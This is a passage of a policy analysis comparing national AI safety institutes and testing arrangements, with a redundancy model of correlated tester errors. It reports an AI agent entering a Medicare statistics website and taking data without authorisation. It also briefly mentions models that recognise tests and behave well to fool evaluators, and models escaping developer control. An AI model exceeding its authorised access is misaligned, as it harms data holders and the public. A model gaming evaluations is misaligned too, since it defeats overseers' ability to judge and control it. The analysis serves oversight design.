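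A proper comparison would require both agencies' results on the same models, and most of those results are secret. If the NSA missed a serious danger this autumn, or caught one that the institute had overlooked, the public would probably not know. The institute's lack of influence in 2026 is also poor evidence about the quality of its tests, because the White House removed one of the institute's directors after four days, kept its staff out of meetings and paused its reports.

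## How other countries divided the work

Testing frontier models before release was a new function for every government that took it up, but it did not necessarily require a new organisation. A government could give the work to an existing agency, set up a small unit inside one, or have several agencies share it. If the weaker version of the duplication argument is right, these arrangements should work about as well as a separate institute. Governments outside the United States have tried most of them, under less political strain than the US institute faced in 2026.

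In 2024, Araujo and colleagues accepted that sectoral agencies would deal better with AI's effects across the economy. But they thought the risks of advanced models called for a dedicated body of specialists, because the models changed so quickly and governments had so much catching up to do. This is a good case for a dedicated team, but it doesn't show that the team needs its own name, budget or legal identity.

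### The United Kingdom

The British government created UK AISI while keeping its policy of relying on existing regulators. In a March 2023 white paper, it had decided against a new AI regulator and asked existing ones to apply five general principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. UK AISI fitted this policy because it would make no rules. It would find out what the underlying models could do, and regulators would still decide how a bank or a hospital could use AI.

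Suppose criminals use an AI model to write fraudulent posts for a social network. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, so it can investigate whether the network did enough about the posts and fine it if it didn't. UK AISI can't fine anyone, but it can test how readily the model helps with fraud and tell the developer. Both aim to reduce fraud, so their work overlaps in GAO's terms, and the overlap grew when the institute changed its focus in 2025. Their activities are still quite different, because Ofcom examines the network's conduct rather than the model.

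The institute works more closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. NCSC has helped it design and secure cyber tests, and the institute has also gained some of the security agencies' knowledge through staff who came from them. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which gives the institute direct access to the prime minister.

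According to Transformer, UK AISI's work informs regulation, and the institute routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies miss. If so, it does not wholly duplicate the work of other British agencies. The public can only partly verify this, because the security agencies may have run secret tests of their own.

The government could plausibly have put the same testers inside NCSC, which already had secure buildings and a duty to understand hackers. But the responsible department had only one AI researcher in mid-2023, so the government would have had to recruit most of the team wherever it was based. A cyber agency would also have been an odd place for research on political persuasion or loss of control.

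### France's federation of existing bodies

The French government tried to do the work of an AI safety institute through existing bodies rather than a separate organisation. On 31 January 2025 it launched the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), a federation with no legal identity of its own. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), INESIA's mission is to bring together the main national bodies that already specialise in the subject. InDiplomacy reported that the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, leads INESIA.

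INESIA has four members:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which knows how attackers work.
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science.
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory.
- PEReN, a team of data scientists who help the state's regulators examine digital platforms.

Together they cover much of what a tester needs. LNE (2025) said it had specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. That is a longer record of testing AI than either the British or the American institute has. LNE resembles the older parts of NIST in this respect, and a French critic could reasonably ask what a new institute would have added.

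But most of those 15 years came before chatbots. A laboratory can score a translation program by comparing its output with a good translation, but judging whether a general-purpose model would help someone grow a virus also takes biologists and access to a version of the model without safeguards. LNE's record is strong evidence of its measurement capacity, but weaker evidence that it could have tested frontier models in 2023.

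INESIA's four members worked together on an analysis of cyber risks to AI, which ANSSI led and 19 countries signed. Two French bodies outside INESIA, the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency, also contributed. ANSSI then used the analysis in a crisis exercise in which participants practised responding to a cyberattack on an AI system (ANSSI, 2025). The exercise was meant to spread good practice, bring AI professionals and cybersecurity experts into closer contact, and explore how they might share information after a serious incident.

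This work aims to protect AI systems from attackers, which was also the original purpose of the NSA's AI Security Center. It does not show what an attacker could do with a new model. There seems to be no public record of INESIA testing an unreleased frontier model, although Mistral, a developer of large language models, is based in France.

A federation could make tests of new models harder to organise. Testers may have only about three weeks with a model, so the members would need to settle in advance which of them signs the agreement with the developer, which keeps the model secure, and who pays for the computing. One member could do all of this for the others without a new legal entity, but it would then be acting much like an institute.

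### Institutes inside host agencies in Asia

Japan, Singapore and South Korea chose designs between the British and French ones. Each has a named institute that foreign governments and companies can deal with, but put it inside an existing organisation with offices, staff and a budget.

Japan's institute has its secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which already worked on cybersecurity and tested the skills of computer engineers. Araujo and colleagues listed evaluations and the development of standards as the institute's main activities, and described its approach to standards as light-touch. The agency was used to giving companies advice they were free to ignore, so developing standards was closer to its existing work than testing AI models for dangerous skills.

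Singapore's government went further in reusing existing institutions. It made the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre it had funded since 2022, its national institute and shifted the centre's work towards safety and evaluations. In late 2024 Araujo and colleagues could not yet tell whether the centre had come to resemble the British and American institutes or had mainly been given a new title. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory.

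These cases weaken the claim that a government needs a separate organisation to take part in this work. They are less informative about whether a host agency could do everything UK AISI does, because there is little public evidence that the Asian institutes have tested frontier models before release. The US institute, also a unit inside an older agency, has done such tests, so having a host is not an obstacle in itself. Its experience suggests that specialist staff and agreements with developers matter more than whether an institute sits inside another agency.

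### The EU AI Office

Unlike all these bodies, the European Union's AI Office can compel developers to cooperate. The European Commission, the Union's executive, launched the office in early 2024 to help enforce the AI Act, which it had proposed in 2021. Araujo and colleagues noted that the office also does an institute's work as a secondary role and represents the Union at meetings of the institutes' international network.

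The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, get access to a model to evaluate it. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU or fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

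If a developer refused to let UK AISI examine a model, the institute could only complain to ministers. The AI Office could start a legal process that might end in a fine. The office's work on standards also feeds into rules that companies must follow, while Japanese and American guidance is advisory.

Unlike drug companies, which must get a new medicine approved before selling it, AI developers do not need approval under the AI Act before releasing a model. The Commission's right to evaluate a model is mainly useful for investigating one that is already on the market or about to reach it. A voluntary tester on good terms with a developer may therefore see a model earlier than a regulator that can demand access. It is not clear from the public record whether the AI Office has tested a frontier model before release.

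The office was a new organisation with a new function, because no European regulator previously had powers over general-purpose models. It also combined testing and enforcement, which other governments kept apart. Developers therefore don't have to answer the same questions from two bodies, but they have to assume that anything they tell the testers could reach the enforcers.

### Australia: existing laws, then an institute, then a regulator

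Australia began with the position that many American critics of the institutes recommend. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 made existing laws the foundation for dealing with AI. Under *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, each regulator would remain responsible for its own field, so the medicines regulator, for example, would oversee AI in medical software. A Treasury review had found that consumers had the same strong protections for AI products as for other goods.

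The same plan created an AI Safety Institute because the government distinguished "upstream" risks from "downstream" harms. Upstream risks come from what a model can do or how its developer built it, while downstream harms are harms to people from the system's use. If a clinic's diagnostic software misread scans, the medicines regulator would deal with the harm. If the model inside the software could also deceive its operators, the institute would study that and warn every regulator whose industry used the model. Regulators would report gaps in the law to the institute.

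Australia's AI Safety Institute sits in the industry department. It says it has its own specialists and also works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. It has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers. A separate body, the National AI Centre, turns the institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses, so the institute does not need to write guidance for each company itself.

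Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for AI, said in a July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, that the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operation. Its team included people who had worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind. Agreements signed in May gave it access to British and Canadian testing methods and knowledge of risks. It had also begun research with the Gradient Institute, an independent research body, on what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, even if each follows its instructions.

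Charlton did not say whether any of the models were still unreleased. Even so, Australia had a working team within about eight months of announcing it, largely by borrowing methods and hiring people from other institutes and companies. The Signals Directorate could probably have built a team to work on hacking in the same way, but it would have had less reason to advise the regulators of workplaces and consumer goods.

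Charlton called the institute a partner of regulators "without being a regulator itself", and said the government would pursue AI safety through every relevant agency. He also said that unaligned AI should not get into critical infrastructure, just as aircraft are not allowed to fly without certification, but his institute had no power to keep such AI out. That week, the legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall asked whether the institute would be enough, and *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) called for more ambition.

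The Australian government was already changing its approach. On 15 July it set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to coordinate agencies and write mandatory AI standards into law, according to the department's *Office of AI*. The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* concluded that the government now thought AI needed purpose-built regulation. But existing ministries kept much of the work. The Attorney-General's Department listed AI priorities on online safety, privacy and workplaces, each led by the minister already responsible for that subject.

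#### The Medicare breach

An incident in June 2026 had meanwhile tested the existing arrangements. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. So (2026) reported in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* that OpenAI told the government in September, by emailing a general public inbox. The information has since become public, and the damage was small.

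PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* provides some of the best evidence from any country about how older agencies cope with a frontier AI problem. According to the review, Australia's procedures for cyber incidents worked well for malicious attacks, but nobody had designed them to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel it was, so they did not consider its wider consequences across government early on. Unlike an ordinary intrusion, which has a culprit with a motive, this one came from a commercial product that had gone beyond what its developer intended, so it raised questions for people outside the cyber agencies.

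The breach also weakened the argument that existing law already covers such incidents. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The review asked the government to consider compulsory reporting of such incidents and changes to criminal law, and the government accepted all its recommendations.

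The institute might not have done better. It had only just begun work when the breach happened, and tests in Canberra could not have revealed an incident that OpenAI had not reported. The main gap was that developers had no duty to report such incidents, and neither a voluntary institute nor the existing regulators could impose one without new law.

#### The planned regulator

On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI safety regulator to enforce six standards on frontier developers. They would have to:

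- keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use
- identify and reduce major risks
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and follow a safety framework
- adapt as the rules and the technology change

The standards still need legislation, and the government has not said how large the penalties would be. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work with the institute on technical oversight. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, also expected more cooperation with the Signals Directorate and other cyber bodies.

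Within a year, a government that had intended to rely on existing law had created or announced an institute, a coordinating office and a regulator. That is fragmentation in GAO's sense, and it may become duplication, depending on how the government carries out the fourth standard. The regulator could use the results of independent assessments carried out by the institute. If it hires its own testers instead, two new Australian bodies could examine the same model for the same dangers. Using the institute's results is cheaper, but developers might then be more guarded in their voluntary work with the institute.

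### Germany's unsettled institute

Germany's national cyber agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), was a strong candidate for the work, but the country's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI security institute. The decision followed a public debate about whether criminals could use Anthropic's Mythos model against the German financial system, according to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026).

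Germany's institute is to analyse what advanced models can do and work with other countries on common standards. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that it would also review whether German laws are adequate for a crisis. A testing laboratory would not normally do this legal work, which seems a natural task for the interior and justice ministries.

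Germany's AI safety institute started work in Berlin on 31 August, according to *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), but it had little fixed structure. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) described its beginnings as "virtual" and its scope as unsettled, and argued for making it a GmbH, a limited company, citing pay and flexibility. In early September, four cities, including Berlin, were still competing to host it.

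Wählisch thought the choice of city mattered much less than three decisions the government had yet to make: the institute's mandate, its relationship with other agencies, and what should happen when its researchers find a serious risk. All three affect duplication. If the institute mainly tests AI models' hacking skills, it will need the same experts as BSI and may serve the same users. If it also covers biological weapons and loss of control, BSI would be a partner in one part of its work, as NCSC is in Britain.

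BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, has called the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor*. This shows that BSI takes the subject seriously and perhaps that it has a mandate, but not that it has tested frontier models. The case for building on BSI is that it has an established staff and understands attackers. The case for a company outside the civil service is that a cyber agency on ordinary public pay scales might lose researchers to AI firms. The government could combine the two by having BSI supply security expertise to a team with its own pay rules.

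### Testing without a frontier developer at home

Only the United Kingdom, among these countries, has a long public record of testing frontier models before release. The comparison looks like this:

| Jurisdiction | What was new | Where the expertise came from | Frontier models tested before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A separate institute for testing | AI researchers, with help from NCSC | Yes, since early 2024 |
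| France | A formal link between existing bodies | ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN | No clear public evidence |
| Japan, Singapore and South Korea | An institute or safety role inside an existing body | Largely the host organisations | Little public evidence |
| European Union | Legal powers over general-purpose models | The AI Office, including its safety unit | Unclear |
| Australia | An institute, with a regulator to follow | Its own staff, the Signals Directorate, CSIRO and foreign institutes | It tests frontier models, but perhaps only released ones |
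| Germany | An institute that is still taking shape | Not yet settled | No public evidence |

The pattern seems to favour a separate, well-staffed institute, but the design is not the only explanation. The British government started first, spent far more than most and had the attention of every leading company at the Bletchley summit. Most of the other countries also have no frontier developer. A company has less to gain from giving an unreleased model to a government if it has no offices in that country and sells little to that government.

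The Australian government has acknowledged this weakness. Its review of the Medicare breach recommended encouraging frontier companies to set up research and safety work in the country, to increase the government's leverage over them. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads a new national council on AI strategy, went further, saying the planned regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, for example by attracting the computers that train models. But a domestic developer is not strictly necessary, since UK AISI tests models that American companies send it voluntarily.

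Countries without an institute still did some of the work of one. Australia helped found the institutes' international network in 2024, a year before it announced its own institute. Australian researchers took part in joint tests of how AI works in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud. A government can evidently organise useful tests through existing research bodies. However, these tests aimed to improve testing methods and did not give the government warning about a particular model before its release.

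The German government seems to have felt it lacked early warning. It already had BSI, but after the alarm over Mythos it still decided to build something new. BSI may have had no access to the model or too few AI specialists, or ministers may have wanted a visible response. The public record does not show which of these reasons led to the decision.

A country without a frontier developer may not need to repeat every test. If UK AISI tests whether a model can break into a standard simulated network and shares the result, a German test of the same skill would mostly duplicate it. A national team is more useful for testing things that foreign teams have little reason to test, such as whether a model's safeguards work in Japanese, or whether it could attack the particular software that runs Australian hospitals. It can also explain foreign results to its own ministers and regulators, which takes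 fewer people and much less computing than testing every new model.

A government that relies on an ally can lose access suddenly. In June 2026, US export controls cut foreign nationals off from two of Anthropic's models, and the US institute had to pause its public reports. A government with no testers of its own would have had to judge those models without access to them or to the reports.

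## Whether overlapping bodies should be merged, coordinated or kept apart

A government that depends on one tester, whether its own or an ally's, has no backup when that tester fails. This is a reason to doubt step 3 of the duplication argument, which holds that a second body costs more than it is worth.

### The case for redundancy

Martin Landau, an American political scientist, defended overlapping agencies in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The article opens with an emergency landing in which the pilot landed safely by using other parts of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem. Landau wrote that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

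Administrators of Landau's time tended to want one agency for each task, with no overlap. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), a post about military purchasing on the blog Acquisition Talk, shows the danger with arithmetic. If a process has 100 steps that each work 99 percent of the time, the whole process works only about 37 percent of the time. An organisation without spare parts therefore has to make every part nearly perfect, which is expensive. Landau relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's result that a system with enough spares can be more reliable than any of its parts. Each spare costs about as much as the last but divides the risk of failure again.

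A second organisation can also expose mistakes that the first has not noticed. According to Acquisition Talk, the Defense Department was paying over $400 million for a rocket launch until SpaceX showed that one could cost less than $100 million.

Jonathan Bendor (1980) tested the theory on city transport in *Redundancy in Public Transit*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate agencies ran buses and trains on overlapping routes. Strikes stopped the buses and mechanical faults stopped the trains, but neither agency's troubles spread to the other, so the system as a whole was more reliable than either part. Washington, D.C. had put both services under one agency. That system was more reliable than Bendor expected, largely because its designers had chosen conservative technology. But its managers concentrated on building the railway and neglected the buses for years. Bendor found no clear evidence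 that the merger itself had saved money, though removing bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

The third case, Minneapolis-St. Paul, is closer to AI testing because the agencies there produced advice. Two regional agencies proposed rival transport plans, and their arguments gave the state legislature a real choice and time to consider it. But the rivalry became too personal, and Bendor suggested formal rules for such contests. Bendor later wrote a book on redundancy in government, *Parallel Systems* (1985).

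An official needs a second opinion on a model even when the first report is reassuring, because the official can't tell whether the model is safe or the tester missed something. Transport is different, since a passenger knows when the trains have stopped and can take a bus.

### What a second tester adds

Suppose two agencies test models for a dangerous skill, and each fails to find it in 20 percent of the models that have it. If their errors are independent, adding the second agency cuts the share of those models that go undetected from 20 percent to 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2).

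But testers often make the same mistakes. If p is each tester's chance of missing the danger and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means the testers always fail together. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both testers miss the danger is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12 percent. If the first tester misses it, the second has a 60 percent chance of missing it too, instead of 20 percent. At a correlation of 1, the joint risk is 20 percent, the same as with one tester, so the government does not reduce the risk by paying for a second.

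These numbers are only an illustration, since testers rarely learn what they have missed. They do show what to look for, however. A second tester helps only if its methods, data or incentives differ from the first tester's:

- Methods: if both agencies run the same benchmark, a badly designed question misleads both. A model that recognises the test and behaves well can fool both too.
- Data: an agency that knows from secret intelligence how hackers work may try an attack that a civilian tester would not think of.
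- Incentives: a private evaluator may fear losing a developer's business, and a government evaluator may fear embarrassing a minister. They are less likely to play down the same result.

Testers' budgets can also affect the correlation. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking skills and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Two testers with small computing budgets could both stop before the model succeeds. In the example above, a government would gain as much from doubling one tester's budget as from hiring a second tester with a correlation of 0.5, if the larger budget cut the first tester's misses from 20 to 12 percent.

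The calculation also assumes that somebody acts when either tester raises the alarm, so false alarms will delay more safe models. If each tester wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models, and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag 19 percent. If officials wait until both testers agree, they avoid many of these delays but lose the extra protection.

*Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) makes a similar distinction for armed forces. It uses "true redundancy" for identical units that do the same job when the commander needs only one of them to succeed, such as two communication lines carrying the same message. When the units differ, it uses the term "mission overlap", as with American nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, which could each inflict massive damage alone but have different weaknesses. Two agencies running the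 same benchmark resemble the communication lines. The second agency is useful if the first loses its staff or its access to models, but not if the benchmark is wrong.

Blanken and Lepore also describe redundancy that has no such purpose. In the 1950s the US Army and Air Force each developed a medium-range missile, and one general thought the two were about as different as a Ford and a Chevrolet. Blanken and Lepore blame the services' wish to expand. An AI agency could have the same motive for duplicating an existing test.

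### How a second body can make matters worse

Adding a second body can even increase the danger. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could reduce security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three reasons, each of which has a counterpart in AI testing.

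The first, common-mode error, is a single fault that defeats every layer of protection, such as a flaw in software that both testers use. The second is "social shirking", in which each guard does less because others are on duty. An agency might run a quick biology test because it assumes another agency is running a thorough one. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. A developer might release a borderline model because two governments have examined it. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simple security system with more and more guards supported two of the three hypotheses.

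The nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. Extra guards might still help substantially, and so might extra testers. Some of the dangers also have fairly simple remedies. Shirking is less likely if each agency is assigned a specific subject and has to report what it tested. Governments can reduce common-mode error by having testers share their results but develop at least some of their methods separately.

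Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and every agency that holds a copy gives spies another target. Having a second agency test the model might therefore lower the chance of missing a danger but raise the chance that a foreign government steals the model.

### What the overlap costs

Published figures for the US institute's budget differ because only some include loan money. Roll Call reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Transformer puts the total at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund.

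UK AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or roughly $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times as much money as its American counterpart, while the Associated Press story on ABC News puts the American budget at about one eighth of the British one. The estimates differ because only the first includes the loan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the American budget at roughly one tenth of the British one. It also cites £100 million for UK AISI, but this was the institute's initial funding, not its annual budget.

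UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. The US institute has about 30 people. The gap in total staff may be wider than these figures suggest, because the British number excludes policy and operations staff.

Even if all of the US institute's hacking tests repeated the NSA's, ending them would save less than $15 million. Duplication would matter more if the institute grew.

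Overlap creates work for developers that does not appear in any agency's budget. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, complains in *Overlapping Agency Jurisdiction* that regulatory overlap imposes "repetitive inspections and data collection efforts". AI testing is voluntary in the United States, but it can be just as repetitive. If three agencies each want a model three weeks before its release, the developer may have to negotiate three agreements, set up three secure connections and give each agency versions with different safeguards. Its engineers would also have to answer three sets of questions while they finish the product.

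A single agreement shared by the agencies could remove most of that work while keeping all the testers. The US institute's current agreements partly do this already, since evaluators from other agencies may take part. A shared agreement is therefore a better answer to the developers' complaint than a single tester.

### Which overlap each remedy would cure

Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, a study of American agencies, that Congress will keep giving agencies related tasks and that merging agencies seldom solves the resulting problems. They avoid the word "redundant" because it suggests literal duplication, when agencies are more often responsible for different parts of a larger job. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, they think mergers would probably reproduce the same coordination problems inside "ever-larger bureaucracies".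 The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, drew on their study for a recommendation on coordination.

Proposals for the US institute would solve different problems, which GAO's terms help to separate.

| Remedy | What it would cure | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption into the rest of NIST | Duplicate guidance from two parts of NIST | Overlap with the NSA on hacking |
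| A lead agency | Fragmentation, where no agency is in charge of a risk or several approach one developer separately | Mistakes by the lead agency itself |
| A joint task force | Accidental duplication, where agencies do not know about each other's tests | Duplication by agencies that refuse to share or stop |
| A move to another department | Some overlap with that department's own experts | Overlap with every other department |
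| Outside research centres | No duplication; they would add overlap in order to catch errors | The extra time and cost |
| A permanent legal basis | Fragmentation caused by unclear or changing duties | Overlap with agencies that the law does not bind |

#### Absorbing or moving the institute

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill to put the institute into statute, would keep it inside NIST but give it a different role on standards from NIST's laboratories. Under the House Science Committee's text, the institute would "support the laboratories" as they develop standards and best practices. The laboratories would therefore lead on guidance and the institute on evaluating models. This would deal with most of the duplication inside NIST without a full merger.

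The bill also allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study moving the institute. The study would compare the advantages and disadvantages of transferring it to another Commerce Department agency or making it a separate agency within the department. It would also include any recommended changes to the institute's powers and funding. The secretary would have to send the study to Congress within 30 days of finishing it.

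Some lawmakers have discussed moving the institute out of the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State, Transformer reported in July 2026. One reason is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with warning the public about an American product. The Energy Department also has national security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

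A move to Energy would bring the institute closer to the experts on nuclear weapons but put it in a different department from NIST's standards work. The institute and the NSA would still both test hacking skills. The Washington transport merger also suggests that managers may neglect whichever service is not their main mission. A department that exists to handle weapons might give little attention to the published comparisons that businesses use.

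#### A lead agency

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a much larger institute within the Commerce Department, called CAISI+, to lead the government's work on severe AI risks. It would have separate directorates for evaluation, research and emergencies, and its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks. If a model escaped its developer's control, for example, the director could call an emergency meeting of senior security officials. This arrangement would fix the most obvious fragmentation in the American system, where no agency is clearly responsible for loss of control.

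FAS estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Much of the setup would involve building a computing facility secure enough to protect model weights from foreign governments. The institute could limit the expense by using the Energy Department's laboratories for less sensitive tests. FAS also wants GAO to assess the results after three years.

A lead agency can reduce the burden on developers by dealing with them on behalf of other agencies. But if it also becomes the only tester, the government loses the protection Landau described. FAS seems aware of this problem, since it later criticised Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set and apply the standard for covered frontier models.

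#### Task forces and coordination from the White House

Freeman and Rossi describe several ways to coordinate agencies that stay separate. One agency can be required to consult another, or to get its consent before acting. Agencies can also sign agreements or make policy jointly, and the president can direct them.

The TRAINS Taskforce, which the US institute chairs, brings agencies together to plan tests, but how well it works depends on how willing its members are to cooperate. A duty to share test results, like President Biden's former 30-day rule, would do more to prevent accidental duplication. It would cost little, although secrecy rules would limit what the institute could learn from the NSA.

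The House bill would strengthen the institute's position in such discussions. The director would have to consult the security agencies, and the commerce secretary would have to report to Congress on these consultations every year. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency meetings it calls on AI policy, which would make it harder to exclude the institute as officials did in spring 2026. But the bill does not require the NSA to consult the institute about its own tests.

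The Trump administration has chosen to coordinate from the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October 2026 that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the institute with him. The administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

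This could prevent duplication, because Cairncross also has a say in which models the NSA covers. But it could also make the institute and the NSA more likely to make the same errors. If both depend on officials who want a model released, both have a reason to play down the same danger. Their methods and data might still differ, but the government would lose some of the benefit of having two testers.

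#### Outside research centres

Federally funded research centres, which private organisations run for the government, would offer a check with different incentives because their contracts restrict outside work. The FAS proposal published in October 2026 would use them as assessors, and it names Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Government officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive covered models before the public does.

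The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has also proposed a new centre of this kind, the National AI Laboratory, to work for the Commerce Department. The main argument for it is that a research centre could pay more than the civil service. FAS says that new PhDs at AI companies frequently earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap. A small version of the laboratory would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. FAS compares a full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

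Federal rules give some protection against duplication here, because the department would first have to show that existing sources could not meet the need. FAS argues that they can't, since the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defence and other centres mostly use AI for scientific discovery. But the government could first try the existing centres as assessors for the security agencies. This would be faster than founding a laboratory, which takes about 18 months, and the government would learn whether these centres can test frontier models before it pays for a new one.

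Another bill, the draft Great American AI Act, would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire licensed private auditors, called "independent verification organizations", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The institute would certify these auditors, who would check whether developers meet the bill's transparency rules. Transformer reports that the draft would also move the institute out of NIST and authorise $100 million for it. The institute could then concentrate on tests that need secret knowledge, although certifying auditors would make it more like a regulator.

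#### A permanent legal basis

The AI Security and Innovation Act has the best-documented progress of the bills that would give the institute a basis in law. Members introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The committee recorded the vote as 29–0. By early December there was no public record of a vote by the full House. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A separate Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also put the institute into law. Senators from both parties introduced it in February, according to MeriTalk.

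The House bill would give the institute less permanence than it seems to. Its provisions would expire after five years, and it would authorise Congress to spend $20 million a year but not require it to. The institute could hire up to 15 experts on special terms, at salaries up to the vice president's. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the authorised amount to $100 million and removing the limit on special hires, but withdrew both amendments. Transformer reports that a procedural rule had kept the committee from authorising more than $20 million.

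The bill would still settle some questions that ministers can now reopen at will. It would legally require the institute to evaluate American and foreign models, and would let the director decide whether to publish the results, though the institute would need developers' consent to disclose their information. The committee also added a duty to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves, which would give the institute a small part of the work on loss of control.

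The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which campaigns for lower taxes and limited government, also wanted the law to set clearer boundaries. In a letter to a House Science Committee subcommittee in January 2026, the foundation's Ryan Nabil argued that federal capacity for testing AI was growing faster than the rules for using it. He asked Congress to distinguish between research, assessment and enforcement, and to set minimum standards for transparency and for correcting mistakes. He warned that technical programmes could otherwise become regulators in practice.

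Suppose the institute finds that a model is unusually good at hacking, and another agency uses that finding to block the model's export. The developer may want to challenge the finding, but a voluntary test has no appeal procedure. The foundation's proposal would require rules for this before the test can have such serious consequences. It would not prevent the NSA from running the same test, because both agencies would be doing assessment. The proposal addresses overlap between testers and enforcers, and it would be useful even if the government had only one tester.
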